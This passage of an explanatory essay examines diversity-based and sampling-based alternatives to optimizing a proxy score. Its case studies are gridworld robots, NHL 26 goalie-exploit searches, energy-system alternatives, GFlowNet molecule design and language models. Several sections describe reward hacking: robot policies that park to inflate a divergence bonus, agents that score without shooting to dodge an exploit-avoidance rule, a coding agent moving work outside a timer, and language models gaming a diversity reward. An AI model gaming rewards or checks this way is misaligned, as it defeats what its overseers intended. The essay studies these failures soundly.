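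The experiments used robots on a 19 by 19 grid divided by walls with doors. Five percent of moves did not go as intended. In a version with four rooms, the reward was 400 for reaching the goal, −200 for hitting an obstacle, and −4 for every other step. With two policies and *λ* = 8, the Frank–Wolfe method reached an average reward of 13.24 and a divergence of 0.50 in 27 seconds. The other method that Ghasemi and colleagues tried took 1,489 seconds and reached an average reward of −39.02 and a divergence of 0.34, because small numerical errors in each round made its policies worse.

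A version with nine rooms gave a reward of 200 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1.2 for each ordinary step. There were six sensible combinations of doors, so the researchers asked for six policies. As *λ* rose to about 8, the policies grew more different and the average reward fell only slightly. Beyond that, the reward dropped sharply. In some of the ten trials, the set of policies with the best total score now included some that never went to the goal, because staying away made them more different from the others.

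A rough calculation shows why this happened near *λ* = 8. Suppose a route to the goal takes 25 steps, with a reward of 200 on one step and −1.2 on each of the other 24. The average is 6.8 per step. A policy that parks the robot forever in an unused corner averages −1.2, which is 8 points lower, but its divergence from every other policy is 1, the maximum. If the policies that reach the goal have an average divergence of 0.5, parking raises that figure by 0.5. Each policy contributes its reward plus 2*λ* times its average divergence from the others, all divided by *k*, to the total. The extra 0.5 therefore adds as much as *λ* points of reward would, so parking increases the total once *λ* passes about 8.

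Even below that point, the method had trouble finding policies that differed enough. At *λ* = 2, several policies were almost identical. In a run with eight policies at *λ* = 8, two pairs still used the same doors. Asking for more policies lowered the average divergence, because the building has a limited number of good routes.

### What a bonus optimizes that a threshold does not

The parked robot exploits the diversity measure. It gets a high total by doing something nobody wants, even though the reward for reaching the goal was sound. Language models have also exploited diversity bonuses during training.

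A fixed minimum distance would have removed the incentive to park in a corner. If the minimum divergence is 0.5, two robots that reach the goal by separate routes already satisfy it, so parking gains nothing. A bonus rewards every increase in difference, so the search continues to increase it after the policies have become usefully different.

A diversity bonus also lets a policy make up for low reward by being very different from the others. In the diverse planning problem, every plan has to stay within the cost limit, however much variety it adds to the set. The objective of Ghasemi and colleagues averages the rewards and sets no minimum for each policy, so it doesn't guarantee the "near-optimal" policies they want. The loss is limited because the divergence has a maximum. At the true optimum, no policy's reward can be more than 2*λ* below the best possible, since otherwise replacing it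 with the best policy would raise the total. With *λ* = 8, however, that allows a loss of 16 points per step, about twice what a robot gives up by parking. In the nine-room example, *λ* would have to be below about 4 to rule out parking for certain.

A distance threshold removes the pressure toward ever stranger plans but not the pressure toward high proxy scores. A planner whose plans must be at least *d* apart can pick one just beyond *d* and use all the rest of its search to raise the proxy score. To remove both pressures, a program would need a minimum distance, a minimum score, and no reward for exceeding either.

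### Choosing from the set and drawing from it

Planning researchers nearly always leave the final choice to a person. This changes the value of variety, because a person who can recognize the better plan gains from having different plans to choose from. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with five plans, of which the user likes two best, two less and one least. If the program shows two plans that the user likes equally, the chance that the list includes a favorite is 1/2. If the user likes the two plans to different degrees, the chance is 3/4.

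In this example, variety helps someone who chooses from the list but makes a random draw less likely to pick a favorite. With two equally liked plans, the draw picks a favorite half the time. With two unequal ones, the list includes a favorite three times in four, but the draw then picks it only half the time, so the overall chance is 3/8.

Eric Drexler's open-agency model, a proposal for organizing advanced AI, uses variety in a similar way. Some AI systems would generate diverse plans, others would critique them and help people choose, and still others would carry out the chosen plan within a fixed budget and schedule. Most of the plans would be discarded. Drexler hopes that separate roles and visible plans will let the system tolerate imperfect parts. Its protection comes from evaluators who know things that the original score leaves out, rather than from a random draw.

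In the vaccine task, a person reading the plans would probably notice the step "switch off cooler". It would be easiest to spot with the two plans for truck 1 side by side, since the cooler is their only difference. But a rule that requires a large action distance between plans excludes that pair.

Evaluators can be wrong too, and choosing the plan they like best is itself a form of optimization, though a weak one when the list is short. Choosing one plan out of six supplies about 2.6 bits of information. Even choosing one out of four billion supplies only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a detailed plan runs to thousands of bytes. Nearly everything in the chosen plan therefore comes from the system that wrote it. If that system puts the same subtle fault into every plan, the evaluators can only reject the whole list.

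### Using forced differences to find exploits

Game developers have used a dissimilarity rule for the opposite purpose, to find as many exploits as possible. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes how Electronic Arts tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of its ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers normally spend hours looking for tricks that beat the goalie too reliably. Reinforcement learning can also find these tricks, but it tends to find the same ones repeatedly.

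Fuchs and colleagues first trained 20 agents to score goals, with nothing to make them differ. The agents learned only two strategies. Nine took a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven took a backhand shot from the right.

Then they trained agents one after another. A goal earned nothing if the agent used the same type of shot as an earlier agent and shot from within two meters of that agent's usual position. Any other goal earned the full reward, with nothing extra for shooting from further away from that position. Ten rounds took 14 hours and produced the two familiar strategies and eight new ones. A longer run of 30 rounds took 48 hours and found 19 strategies that scored at least 10% of the time, only three of them in the last 11 rounds.

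Fuchs and colleagues showed the results of their first run to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. Requiring the strategies to differ uncovered more exploits than repeated searches without that rule, which is what the developers wanted. But it is a warning for anyone who plans to carry out one of the strategies, because each time the rule closed off a successful strategy, the next agent searched just as hard for another weakness in the goalie.

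The study doesn't show whether a random pick from the varied list is more likely to be an exploit than a strategy from an ordinary run. Some of the strategies are legitimate ways to score, and the company keeps secret which ones are exploits so that players can't use them. The two strategies that kept coming up without the rule may be exploits. If they are, the varied list might be safer to draw from.

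The agents also got around the rule in ways no one intended. Some learned to score without shooting. The program recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so at first these goals never went on the list of strategies to avoid. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. The program stored the average position, and about a third of the agent's shots fell outside the two-meter circle around it, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying those shots. An agent that switched between two spots more than four meters apart could even leave most of its shots outside the circle, and the next agent could then repeat the whole strategy as if it were new.

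Testers can also start the same list with strategies they already know, so that agents earn nothing for those from the first round. This keeps known exploits out of the results, as far as the two-meter rule recognizes them, and directs the search toward unknown ones.

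## Energy models that look for different near-optimal systems

Energy models help governments and grid companies decide what to build. Given the expected demand for energy, the weather and the price of each technology, a model calculates the cheapest combination of power stations, storage and transmission lines that would meet the demand. Low cost is the proxy score. Because cost leaves out much that people care about, many modelers also search for designs that are almost as cheap as the best one but very different from it, a method called modeling to generate alternatives. It resembles the first three steps of the four-step procedure, but a person makes the final choice.

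Brill made the original argument in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). Planners were using optimization to obtain "the answer", although their models left out important parts of the problem. Adding more objectives doesn't necessarily fix this. The best plan for the whole problem may be inferior in the model, meaning that another plan does at least as well on every modeled objective and better on at least one. Brill wanted planners to use models to generate alternatives and stimulate human creativity instead.

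### Searching within a cost margin

The usual method has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest design, and call its cost *v*.
2. Choose a margin *ε*, such as 10%, and accept only designs that cost at most (1 + *ε*)*v*. These designs form the near-optimal set.
3. Drop the goal of low cost, give the program a new goal that leads away from the designs it has already found, and solve again.
4. Repeat step 3 with new goals until there are enough designs.

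Versions differ mainly in step 3. The oldest, hop-skip-jump, dates from 1982 and minimizes the use of technologies that appeared in earlier designs. Another minimizes and then maximizes the use of each technology in turn, and others give the technologies random weights.

Suppose demand is exactly 10 units, wind power costs 1 per unit and solar power costs 1.05. The cheapest design is all wind and costs 10, so a 10% margin allows a total cost of 11. All solar costs 10.5 and qualifies, as does every mixture. Hop-skip-jump penalizes wind because the first design used it, so its next design is all solar. A search for the two most different designs also returns all wind and all solar. Under uniform sampling, in which every amount of solar from 0 to 10 is equally likely, 80% of draws include at least one unit of each technology.

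Mixtures look milder, but whether they are safer depends on how a hidden harm grows. Suppose solar has a harm that the model ignores. These are the expected harms under three assumptions:

| Hidden harm from *s* units of solar | Coin toss between the extremes | Even sampling |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 5 | 5 |
| *s*² | 50 | 33 |
| 10 if there is any solar at all | 5 | 10 |

Sampling evenly helps if large amounts of something harmful do disproportionate damage. It makes things worse if a small amount is enough to cause the whole harm, because nearly every mixture contains some.

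### How far real systems were from the cheapest path

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) tested whether cost alone explains what a country builds by modeling the UK's electricity system from 1990 to 2014, using historical demand and, where records existed, historical costs. By 2014 the real system had cost 16% more than the cheapest modeled path with future costs discounted at 3.5% a year, and 12% more at 8%. Across 500 runs at each rate with varied costs, demand and technology data, the gap ranged from 9% to 23%.

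Some of the reasons are the kind Brill had in mind. In the early 1990s British companies built gas power stations much faster than the model did. The regulator wanted new companies to compete with the dominant coal generators, and it let electricity suppliers pass the cost of gas power on to customers despite evidence that the new stations could be more expensive than the ones they replaced. The model built more nuclear power than Britain did, where nuclear faced uncertain public support and the industry's debts. It also built fewer renewables after 2005 because it included no climate policy.

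However, the model's inputs also included the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after the 2008 financial crisis, which investors could not anticipate. Part of the gap therefore reflects investors' ignorance of the future rather than other goals, and the study doesn't separate the two.

At the 3.5% rate, the gap by 2014 was at least 13% in every run, so a 10% margin would have excluded the real system. Trutnevyte set the margins at 23% and 17% to match the largest gaps found, so the cost range of the near-optimal designs unsurprisingly included the real system's cost. Even with these margins, a sampled design would resemble the real system only by luck. The earlier conference version, *Does cost optimisation approximate the real-world energy transition?* (2014), applied a margin of up to 17% to the UK's future from 2010 to 2050 and got significantly different technologies.

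A later paper from the same group, *Electricity market governance and the historical performance of electricity transitions* (Jaxa-Rozen, Wen and Trutnevyte, 2025), found that relative costs and emissions intensity were lowest in European countries that liberalized their electricity markets late and strongly supported renewables. A pure cost model also leaves out market rules like these.

### Why searches for difference end at corners

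Most energy models are linear, meaning every cost and constraint is a sum of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. The near-optimal set is then a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in many more than three dimensions. A linear goal such as "as much solar as possible" always has a best solution at a corner. From any other point, the program can move in a straight line to a face, then along it to an edge, and along that to a corner, without making the result worse.

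Many of these corners lie on the cost limit. If the margin in the wind and solar example is 2% instead of 10%, the limit is 10.2. Each unit of solar adds 0.05 to the cost, so the design with the most solar has 4 units of solar and 6 of wind, and costs exactly 10.2. Trutnevyte noticed the same effect in the UK model, where many near-optimal designs cost exactly the maximum allowed. In these cases, the program no longer minimizes cost, but it optimizes something else just as strongly and uses the whole margin to do so.

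Maximizing distance can have the same effect. Distance from a fixed design is convex, so the furthest design is again at a corner. With several designs to stay away from, max-min and max-sum selection give different results. If the all-wind and all-solar designs have already been chosen, max-min selection picks 5 units of each. Max-sum selection doesn't favor that mixture, because every mixture has the same total distance to the two extremes.

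A plan at a corner can be a bad choice if the model has errors. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (Viens, Skolfield and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiny network with two equally cheap generators. A standard simplified model ignores the power lost in the lines, and the solver had generator 1 supply everything. In a fuller model that plan doesn't work, because the lost power has to come from generator 2, which is switched off. The most different plan has generator 2 supply everything, and it fails for the same reason. Splitting the load equally is just as cheap in the simplified model and leaves both generators running. Requiring the two plans to differ as much as possible would therefore produce two faulty plans, while drawing uniformly at random from all the equally cheap ways of splitting the load would almost certainly avoid the fault.

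### Sampling the near-optimal set evenly

Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, sample the entire near-optimal set instead of collecting a few designs at its corners. Their method relies on convexity, the property that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. It first finds the cheapest design and the acceptable designs that use the most and least of each technology, and joins these points into a solid. It then searches outward from each face of the solid, adds any new designs it finds, and repeats this until the volume stops growing. It then cuts the solid into simplexes (triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and draws designs from each in proportion to its volume.

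They tried this on a model of the electricity system in 30 European countries, with carbon dioxide emissions 95% below the 1990 level and a 10% cost margin. They mapped the set with 244 runs of the model, then drew 500,000 designs from it with almost no extra computation. Wind and solar capacity each varied by more than a terawatt. A comparison method that minimized and maximized each technology needed only 12 runs, but every alternative it found used the full cost margin. The evenly sampled designs were mostly closer to the optimum, with few at the extremes.

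Pedersen and colleagues suggest that designs in the crowded regions are more likely to get built, because there are more ways to arrive at them. I think they read too much into the geometry. The method handles at most about ten dimensions, so it works with totals such as all the wind power in Europe, and it samples those totals evenly rather than the many ways of dividing them among countries.

The modeler's choice of totals can change how often an even sample produces a given result. In the wind and solar example, wind supplies more than half of the power in 50% of even draws. If the modeler lists rooftop solar and solar farms as separate technologies at the same price, that happens in only 25% of draws, even though the available power is the same. An even sample therefore can't replace a quantilizer's base distribution.

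Sampling designs evenly shows how unusual the cheapest one can be. In *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025) sampled around a million designs this way for making hydrogen in Morocco and sending it to Belgium. The cheapest designs for shipping it as hydrogen, ammonia or methane had almost no battery storage, while designs within 10% of the lowest cost had up to 60 gigawatt-hours. In general, the cheapest design was not the most common type.

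The method doesn't work for every planner. Combining half of one power system with half of another produces a workable power system, but doing the same with two computer programs usually doesn't produce a working program.

### Measuring what a search has missed

A list of alternatives can look varied and still leave out whole types of design. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) measures how much a search might have missed by keeping an inner and an outer region, with the true near-optimal set between them. The inner region contains every mixture of the designs found so far, and these mixtures are all near-optimal because the near-optimal set is convex. The outer region contains everything the search has not yet ruled out.

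The coverage measure is the largest gap between these regions,

*d* = max over *z* in the outer region of [min over *y* in the inner region of (max over technologies *i* of |*zᵢ* − *yᵢ*|)],

where *zᵢ* and *yᵢ* are capacities in gigawatts (GW). If *d* is 1 GW, every near-optimal design is within 1 GW, for each technology, of some mixture that the planner already has. In the wind and solar example, suppose a search has found designs with 0 to 6 units of solar but has ruled out only those with more than 10. The gap is then 4 units.

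ORACLE takes the point in the outer region that is furthest from the inner region, finds the near-optimal design closest to that point, and adds this design to the inner region. If the point itself is not near-optimal, ORACLE also cuts it off the outer region. It repeats this until *d* is small enough.

Turan and colleagues tested the method on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050, with a 10% margin and six types of power plant. ORACLE reduced the gap to 1 GW in 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW in 144. None of the five older methods in the comparison reached 1 GW in 200 rounds. The better ones went from about 40 GW to about 4.5 GW, and hop-skip-jump hardly improved. (The comparison left out the method of Pedersen and colleagues because of its computing cost.)

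The omissions could mislead a planner. ORACLE found a near-optimal design with a lot of gas, wind and solar power, and the closest design from hop-skip-jump was very different. A planner who saw only the hop-skip-jump designs might conclude that a lot of wind rules out gas and solar. Another ORACLE design combined moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, but the closest design from the method that minimizes and maximizes each technology had a lot of wind and no solar.

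These results make some of the older methods look worse than they are. The inner regions of three of them had about the same volume as ORACLE's, so much of their large gap came from failing to prove that no other designs were left. They still missed some designs by well over 0.1 GW, but the search for missed designs measured the distance to the individual designs on each list, not to mixtures of them. A planner might have been able to get the moderate design by averaging some of the extreme ones. The results are less misleading about hop-skip-jump, since its inner region was tiny.

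ORACLE slows down as the number of designs grows, because finding the furthest point is a hard problem. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, October 2026) proves that a furthest point always lies at a corner of the outer region, so its program can keep a list of the corners and check the distance from each. On a model of electricity in 34 European countries, with eight capacities and a 5% margin, this step never took more than 7 seconds, while ORACLE's version took more than eight hours by round 94.

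The new program stopped after 247 rounds, when the gap was 4% of each technology's range. That is still fairly coarse for Europe, where 4% of the range for fixed solar panels is about 44 GW. Each round runs the energy model twice, which typically takes six or seven minutes in total, so the whole search takes about a day.

### Features common to every near-optimal design

Searching the corners is the right way to find out what every near-optimal design has in common. To test whether wind power is essential, a planner minimizes wind within the cost margin. If the minimum is above zero, every near-optimal design includes some wind. Modelers call such features must-haves, and call a technology that appears in no near-optimal design a must-avoid. Random sampling can suggest a must-have but can't prove it, because the sample may miss a rare exception.

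Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, looked for different near-optimal designs of a fully renewable European electricity system. With a 0.5% cost increase, onshore wind capacity could change by about 200 GW in either direction. Europe could do without onshore wind for 4% more, without offshore wind for 7.5% more, or without solar for 10% more. But every design within 10% of the lowest cost needed more than 500 GW of onshore and offshore wind combined, about two thirds of the amount in the cheapest design, along with some hydrogen storage and some new transmission capacity.

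Two technologies can each be optional even if every design needs at least one of them. Kchaou and colleagues also found this in the Moroccan hydrogen study. Outside the methanol designs, the only required technology was the electrolyzer, which makes the hydrogen. Designs could leave out wind or solar, but not both, because the plant has no grid connection. The methanol designs needed at least 12 GW of solar and 16 GWh of hydrogen storage because the equipment that makes methanol has to run continuously.

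A feature can also appear in every result without being a must-have. *Low-regret Pathways for the Energy Transition under Uncertainty* (2026) computed the cheapest path for Switzerland under 1,000 different sets of assumptions. All 1,000 paths included a large expansion of solar power, electric road transport, heat pumps in district heating and the end of nuclear power. This is good evidence that these choices don't depend on a particular price forecast. But every path was the cheapest for its assumptions, so the results don't show that a slightly more expensive path must include them.

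Must-haves limit the protection that variety can provide. If wind power had a serious harm that the model ignored, every near-optimal European design would share it, and neither requiring dissimilar designs nor picking one at random within the margin could remove it.

### A mispriced technology, and the people who choose

As in diverse planning, variety helps a person who chooses from the list more than it helps a random draw. In a small example from Viens and colleagues, the best solution scores 100 on the modeled objective and 1 on a second objective that the model ignores. Accepting 99 on the first makes a score of 100 possible on the second, and a person who cares about the second can pick that solution. An even draw from everything within 1% of the optimum would average only about 34 on the second objective. If lower scores on the second objective were better, the draw would do worse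 than the original optimum, which already had the lowest score.

Errors in the cost itself are more dangerous, since the cost also determines which designs qualify. Suppose the wind and solar model also includes geothermal power, and someone has entered its cost as 0.5 per unit when it is really 3. The cheapest design is all geothermal, at an apparent cost of 5, and a 10% margin allows 5.5. Each unit of wind in place of geothermal adds 0.5, so a design can include at most one unit of wind. The error therefore makes geothermal a must-have, supplying at least 9 of the 10 units in every near-optimal design, and the real cost of each design is at least 28.

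A fixed budget of 11, set before the search, would have kept all the wind and solar designs in the set. Drawing among the three extremes with equal probability would then pick geothermal a third of the time. This is a good reason for the four-step procedure to use a fixed threshold rather than a margin below the best score.

If planners can list the ways in which their assumptions may be wrong, they can do better than a random draw. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (2026) first finds the best path for an industrial energy system under each of seven possible sets of prices. In their worst cases, these paths did 6.1% to 30.9% worse than the best path for the prices that occurred. A path chosen to make the worst case as good as possible did at most 2.2% worse, because it included connections to both the natural gas and the hydrogen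 grid and could switch between them. A random draw among the first seven paths could not have produced it. But this method needs a list of possible errors, which can't include an exploit that nobody has thought of.

None of these studies shows how often a random draw would pick an exploit plan, because energy planners don't choose designs at random. An energy model also chooses only among technologies that somebody has entered, so it can't invent a new trick, as a coding agent can when it moves work outside a timer. Most importantly, people review the designs before anyone builds them. An engineer who saw that every option relied on geothermal power at half the price of wind would probably check the price, but an automated planner that draws one option and carries it out does so without that review.

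## Designing molecules by sampling in proportion to a score

Unlike energy planners, some designers of drugs and proteins choose at random which designs to test. They use generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example by assembling a molecule from fragments, and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. A molecule with twice the reward of another should therefore turn up twice as often.

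The reward usually comes from a computed score that designers know to be unreliable. *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) describes how antibiotic developers might screen about a million candidates by computer, test a thousand on bacteria, try ten in mice and take one to human trials. Each stage can reveal faults that the previous one missed. If a candidate fails at a later stage, its near-copies will probably fail too, so a varied batch is more likely to include one that passes.

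### How a GFlowNet learns

Suppose the objects are the two-letter strings AA, AB, BA and BB, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The total reward is 10, and strings that start with B account for 7 of it. The network should therefore choose B as the first letter with probability 7/10 and, after B, choose A with probability 3/7. BA then comes up with probability 7/10 × 3/7 = 3/10, which is its share of the total reward.

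Nobody can add up the rewards of 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, so a neural network has to learn these probabilities from examples. The usual training rule, called trajectory balance, gives each route to a finished object *x* a loss of

(log [*Z* × *P*_F / (*R*(*x*) × *P*_B)])²,

where *R*(*x*) is the object's reward and *Z* is the network's current estimate of the total reward. *P*_F is the probability of taking all the building steps on the route, and *P*_B is the probability of undoing them in reverse. The rule needs *P*_B because several routes can lead to the same molecule, which would otherwise come up too often.

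A string built from left to right has only one route, so *P*_B is 1 and the loss is zero when *P*_F = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. If the network gave BA a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.3, the loss would be about 0.03, and training would push the probability up. Once the loss is zero on every route, the network samples exactly in proportion to reward.

### When proportional sampling stops being mild

Researchers often raise the reward to a power *β*, which makes the probability of each object

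*P*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)^*β* / Σ *R*(*y*)^*β*.

A higher power makes the sampling sharper, meaning that it favors high rewards more strongly. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary candidates with a reward of 1 and a single exploit with a reward of 10:

| Power *β* | Chance of drawing the exploit | Amplification compared with an even draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 10 |
| 2 | 9% | 91 |
| 3 | 50% | 500 |
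| 4 | 91% | 910 |
| 8 | 99.999% | 1,001 |

Jain and colleagues used a power of 3. *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) used powers of 3, 5, 6 and 8 for different tasks. How extreme the sampling was depends on the spread of the rewards as well as the power. If the exploit's reward were only 1.2, its chance of being sampled at a power of 8 would be 0.4%.

Designers may also filter candidates by score after sampling. Jain and colleagues drew five times as many candidates as they needed and kept the highest-scoring 20%. In the example, drawing five candidates at a power of 3 and keeping the best one would return the exploit 97% of the time.

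*Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025), which presents a rival method, found that GFlowNets produce diverse molecules but can need more evaluations to find good ones. This is a reason to make sampling favor high scores more strongly. *Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) tested two ways of doing so on a library of about 30,000 molecules. Raising the score to a power before sampling found about 20% of the library's top 1% after 1,000 evaluations, using the best power tested. Drawing 500 candidates in each round and evaluating only the 50 with the highest predicted scores found about 50% with the same number of evaluations. Because the experiment used the score as the true measure of quality, it can't show how often these methods would pick molecules that exploit errors in the score.

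Even mild proportional sampling lacks the quantilizer's trusted base distribution. At a power of 1, it can multiply a candidate's chance of being drawn by at most the highest reward divided by the average reward, which is about 10 in the example. But that multiple is relative to an even draw from everything the program can build, and most of those molecules may be useless or dangerous. The sampling probabilities also depend on where the reward scale starts. Adding 9 to every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts the exploit's chance at a power of 1 from 1% to 0.2%.

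One remedy is to multiply each reward by the candidate's probability under a trusted distribution. If ordinary chemists would propose the exploit one time in a billion, and the average reward of their proposals is 1, the sampler would pick it about ten times in a billion at a power of 1. *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) partly does this by adding prior chemical knowledge to a GFlowNet. However, chemists' ability to make a molecule is no evidence that it is safe.

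### A varied batch and a faulty score

Jain and colleagues put a GFlowNet inside an active-learning loop, in which each round of tests improves the score for the next:

1. Train five neural networks on the sequences tested so far. Their average prediction, plus a small bonus where they disagree, becomes the reward.
2. Train the GFlowNet on that reward, taking half of the training examples from sequences with known results.
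3. Sample candidates, keep the top fifth by score and test them.
4. Add the results to the data and repeat.

They tested the method on three tasks. The first was to design short proteins that kill microbes, in ten rounds of 1,000 candidates. The other two were to design eight-letter DNA sequences that bind to a human protein and variants of a jellyfish protein that glow brightly, each in a single round of 128 candidates. The researchers scored the candidates without new laboratory experiments. For DNA, they looked up existing measurements of every possible sequence, and for the proteins, they used a separately trained model to predict the results.

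The table compares the GFlowNet with two of the other methods. DynaPPO uses reinforcement learning to seek high scores. COMs starts from known sequences and improves them using a deliberately cautious score. Diversity is the average distance between two sequences in the final set, and novelty is the average distance from a sequence to the nearest one in the starting data.

| Task | Method | Test score | Diversity | Novelty |
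|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial proteins | GFlowNet | 0.932 | 22.3 | 28.4 |
| | DynaPPO | 0.938 | 12.1 | 9.3 |
| | COMs | 0.761 | 19.4 | 26.5 |
| DNA binding | GFlowNet | 0.84 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| | DynaPPO | 0.58 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| | COMs | 0.74 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Glowing proteins | GFlowNet | 0.05 | 21.6 | 31.5 |
| | DynaPPO | 0.05 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| | COMs | 0.831 | 8.6 | 10.3 |

On the antimicrobial task, the GFlowNet matched DynaPPO's score with much more variety. On the DNA task, it had the best score of the nine methods in the comparison, though not the most diverse sequences. On the glowing proteins, it produced the most diverse and novel batch of all, and the batch was almost worthless. (Jain and colleagues corrected these last results after publication. An appendix table with much higher scores seems to predate the correction.)

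The problem was the learned score, which was trained on 5,000 variants of a single protein and, as Jain and colleagues explain, can have false peaks elsewhere. Variety doesn't help much if false peaks outnumber real ones. Suppose 1,000 sequences deserve a reward of 10, but the score also gives 10 to one in every million unfamiliar sequences. If there are a trillion unfamiliar sequences, a million of them are false winners, and a draw from the top scorers picks a real one only about once in a thousand times. Raising the reward to a higher or lower power doesn't change this, because real and false winners have the same reward.

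DynaPPO failed just as badly, so replacing maximization with proportional sampling made no difference here. The three methods that did well all stayed fairly close to the known sequences. Staying close wasn't enough, since CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, had about the same novelty as COMs and scored only 0.06.

### Keeping the search near known sequences

In *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a harder version of the DNA task, with only 1,024 starting sequences, all close to one particular sequence. The learned score was accurate on those sequences, but its correlation with the true values fell sharply for sequences further away.

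Their remedy, called conservative search, starts from a known sequence, usually a high-scoring one. It blanks out each letter with probability *δ*, and the GFlowNet fills in the blanks. A *δ* of 1 blanks out every letter, which gives the original method of Jain and colleagues. Kim and colleagues normally start with a *δ* of 0.5 for short sequences and 0.05 for long proteins, and they lower it wherever the score's uncertainty estimate is high.

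This limits how far the search can move from known sequences, whatever the score. To produce a sequence that differs from every known one in at least *m* places, the program must blank out all of those places, so the sequence's probability is at most *δ*^*m*. When *δ* is 0.01 and the protein has 238 letters, the program changes ten or more letters less than once in a thousand draws, but it can still easily produce an exploit two letters away from a known sequence.

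On a harder benchmark for glowing proteins, with 15 rounds of 256 candidates, the median scores of the best 128 proteins were:

| *δ* | Medium difficulty | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original method) | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 0.86 |

The best setting changes only two or three letters at a time. AdaLead, a simpler method that repeatedly mutates good sequences, scored 0.93 and 0.75, so much of the gain seems to come from staying close to known sequences. Conservative search reduced variety only slightly, if at all. In one version of the antimicrobial task, it lowered diversity from 28.5 to 25.4 and raised the average score from 0.919 to 0.938. As in the earlier study, the protein scores came from a trained model instead of laboratory tests.

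*Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* found a similar benefit for small molecules. Its GFlowNet, HELiX, takes apart a molecule that already binds to the target and rebuilds it differently. When the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to scores that typically run from 0 to 8.5, HELiX did almost as well as before, while a GFlowNet that built molecules from scratch did much worse. But random noise is easier to withstand than a consistent flaw in the score that a model can exploit. And although HELiX started from a good molecule, properties that the reward left out got worse than in the original.

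### Testing a batch and acting on one draw

In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in the laboratory by searching for antibiotics against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Their program borrows the idea of sampling by score, though it is not a GFlowNet. It assembles molecules from purchasable building blocks and chooses each combination with a probability proportional to *e*^(*V*/*τ*), where *V* is the combination's predicted value and *τ* controls how strongly the choice favors high values. The program adjusts *τ* automatically to keep new molecules about as different from earlier ones as the user wants.

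Swanson and colleagues then explicitly required the molecules to differ from one another. They took those that passed thresholds for predicted activity and solubility and differed enough from known antibiotics, and looked for the largest set in which no two had a similarity above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the 150 with the highest predicted activity from each version of the program and narrowed these down by availability and predicted toxicity.

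Suppliers managed to make 79 of the molecules, and 13 of them stopped bacterial growth at a low dose. None of 44 randomly chosen molecules did. Infected wounds in mice treated with synthecin, one of the 13, had less than a hundredth as many bacteria as those in untreated mice. The study doesn't show what the dissimilarity rule contributed, because the competing methods went through the same filter. An older version of the program, which always takes the option it rates highest, produced no potent molecules out of 38, but it also learns differently.

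The rule also let through molecules with a lot in common. At least four of the potent ones shared a building block. A harmful building block could have got through in the same way, like the switched-off cooler in the vaccine plans.

Swanson and colleagues also ran a GFlowNet. It produced 1,152 molecules that passed the computed filters, compared with 186 and 205 from the two versions of their own program. The filters included a score for how easy a molecule is to make, but when the researchers asked the suppliers' chemists about molecules from the GFlowNet and another generator, the chemists offered to make only a limited number, at up to 62 times the cost. The researchers did not test any of these molecules in the laboratory.

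A success rate of 13 in 79 is very good for someone who can test the whole batch. For someone who has to draw one molecule and use it, it means failure five times out of six. Variety helps only the person who tests the batch. Suppose each molecule has a 16% chance of working:

| Batch of ten | Chance that at least one works | Chance that a random draw works |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies that all work or all fail | 16% | 16% |
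| Molecules that succeed or fail independently | 83% | 16% |

A molecule that scores well but doesn't work also does little harm in the laboratory. It wastes one synthesis and one test, and chemists discover the mistake before any patient takes the drug.

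## Language models that gamed a reward for diversity

A trained language model tends to produce a batch of near-copies unless its developers work to prevent it. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, named only 18 different shades when given the request "Name a shade of blue" 100 times. Six requests for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists all produced *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Developers can reward variety during training, but the reward is a second proxy for the model to raise, and some models have learned to raise it without giving users any more real choice.

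### Why repeated answers resemble one another

Developers usually train language models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

(expected reward) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*_ref).

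Here *π* is the trained model's probability for each answer, *π*_ref is the probability before this training, and KL measures how far *π* has moved from *π*_ref.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the loss of variety to this penalty. If raters have to choose between two answers, the best possible model under the formula gives answer *y* a probability proportional to

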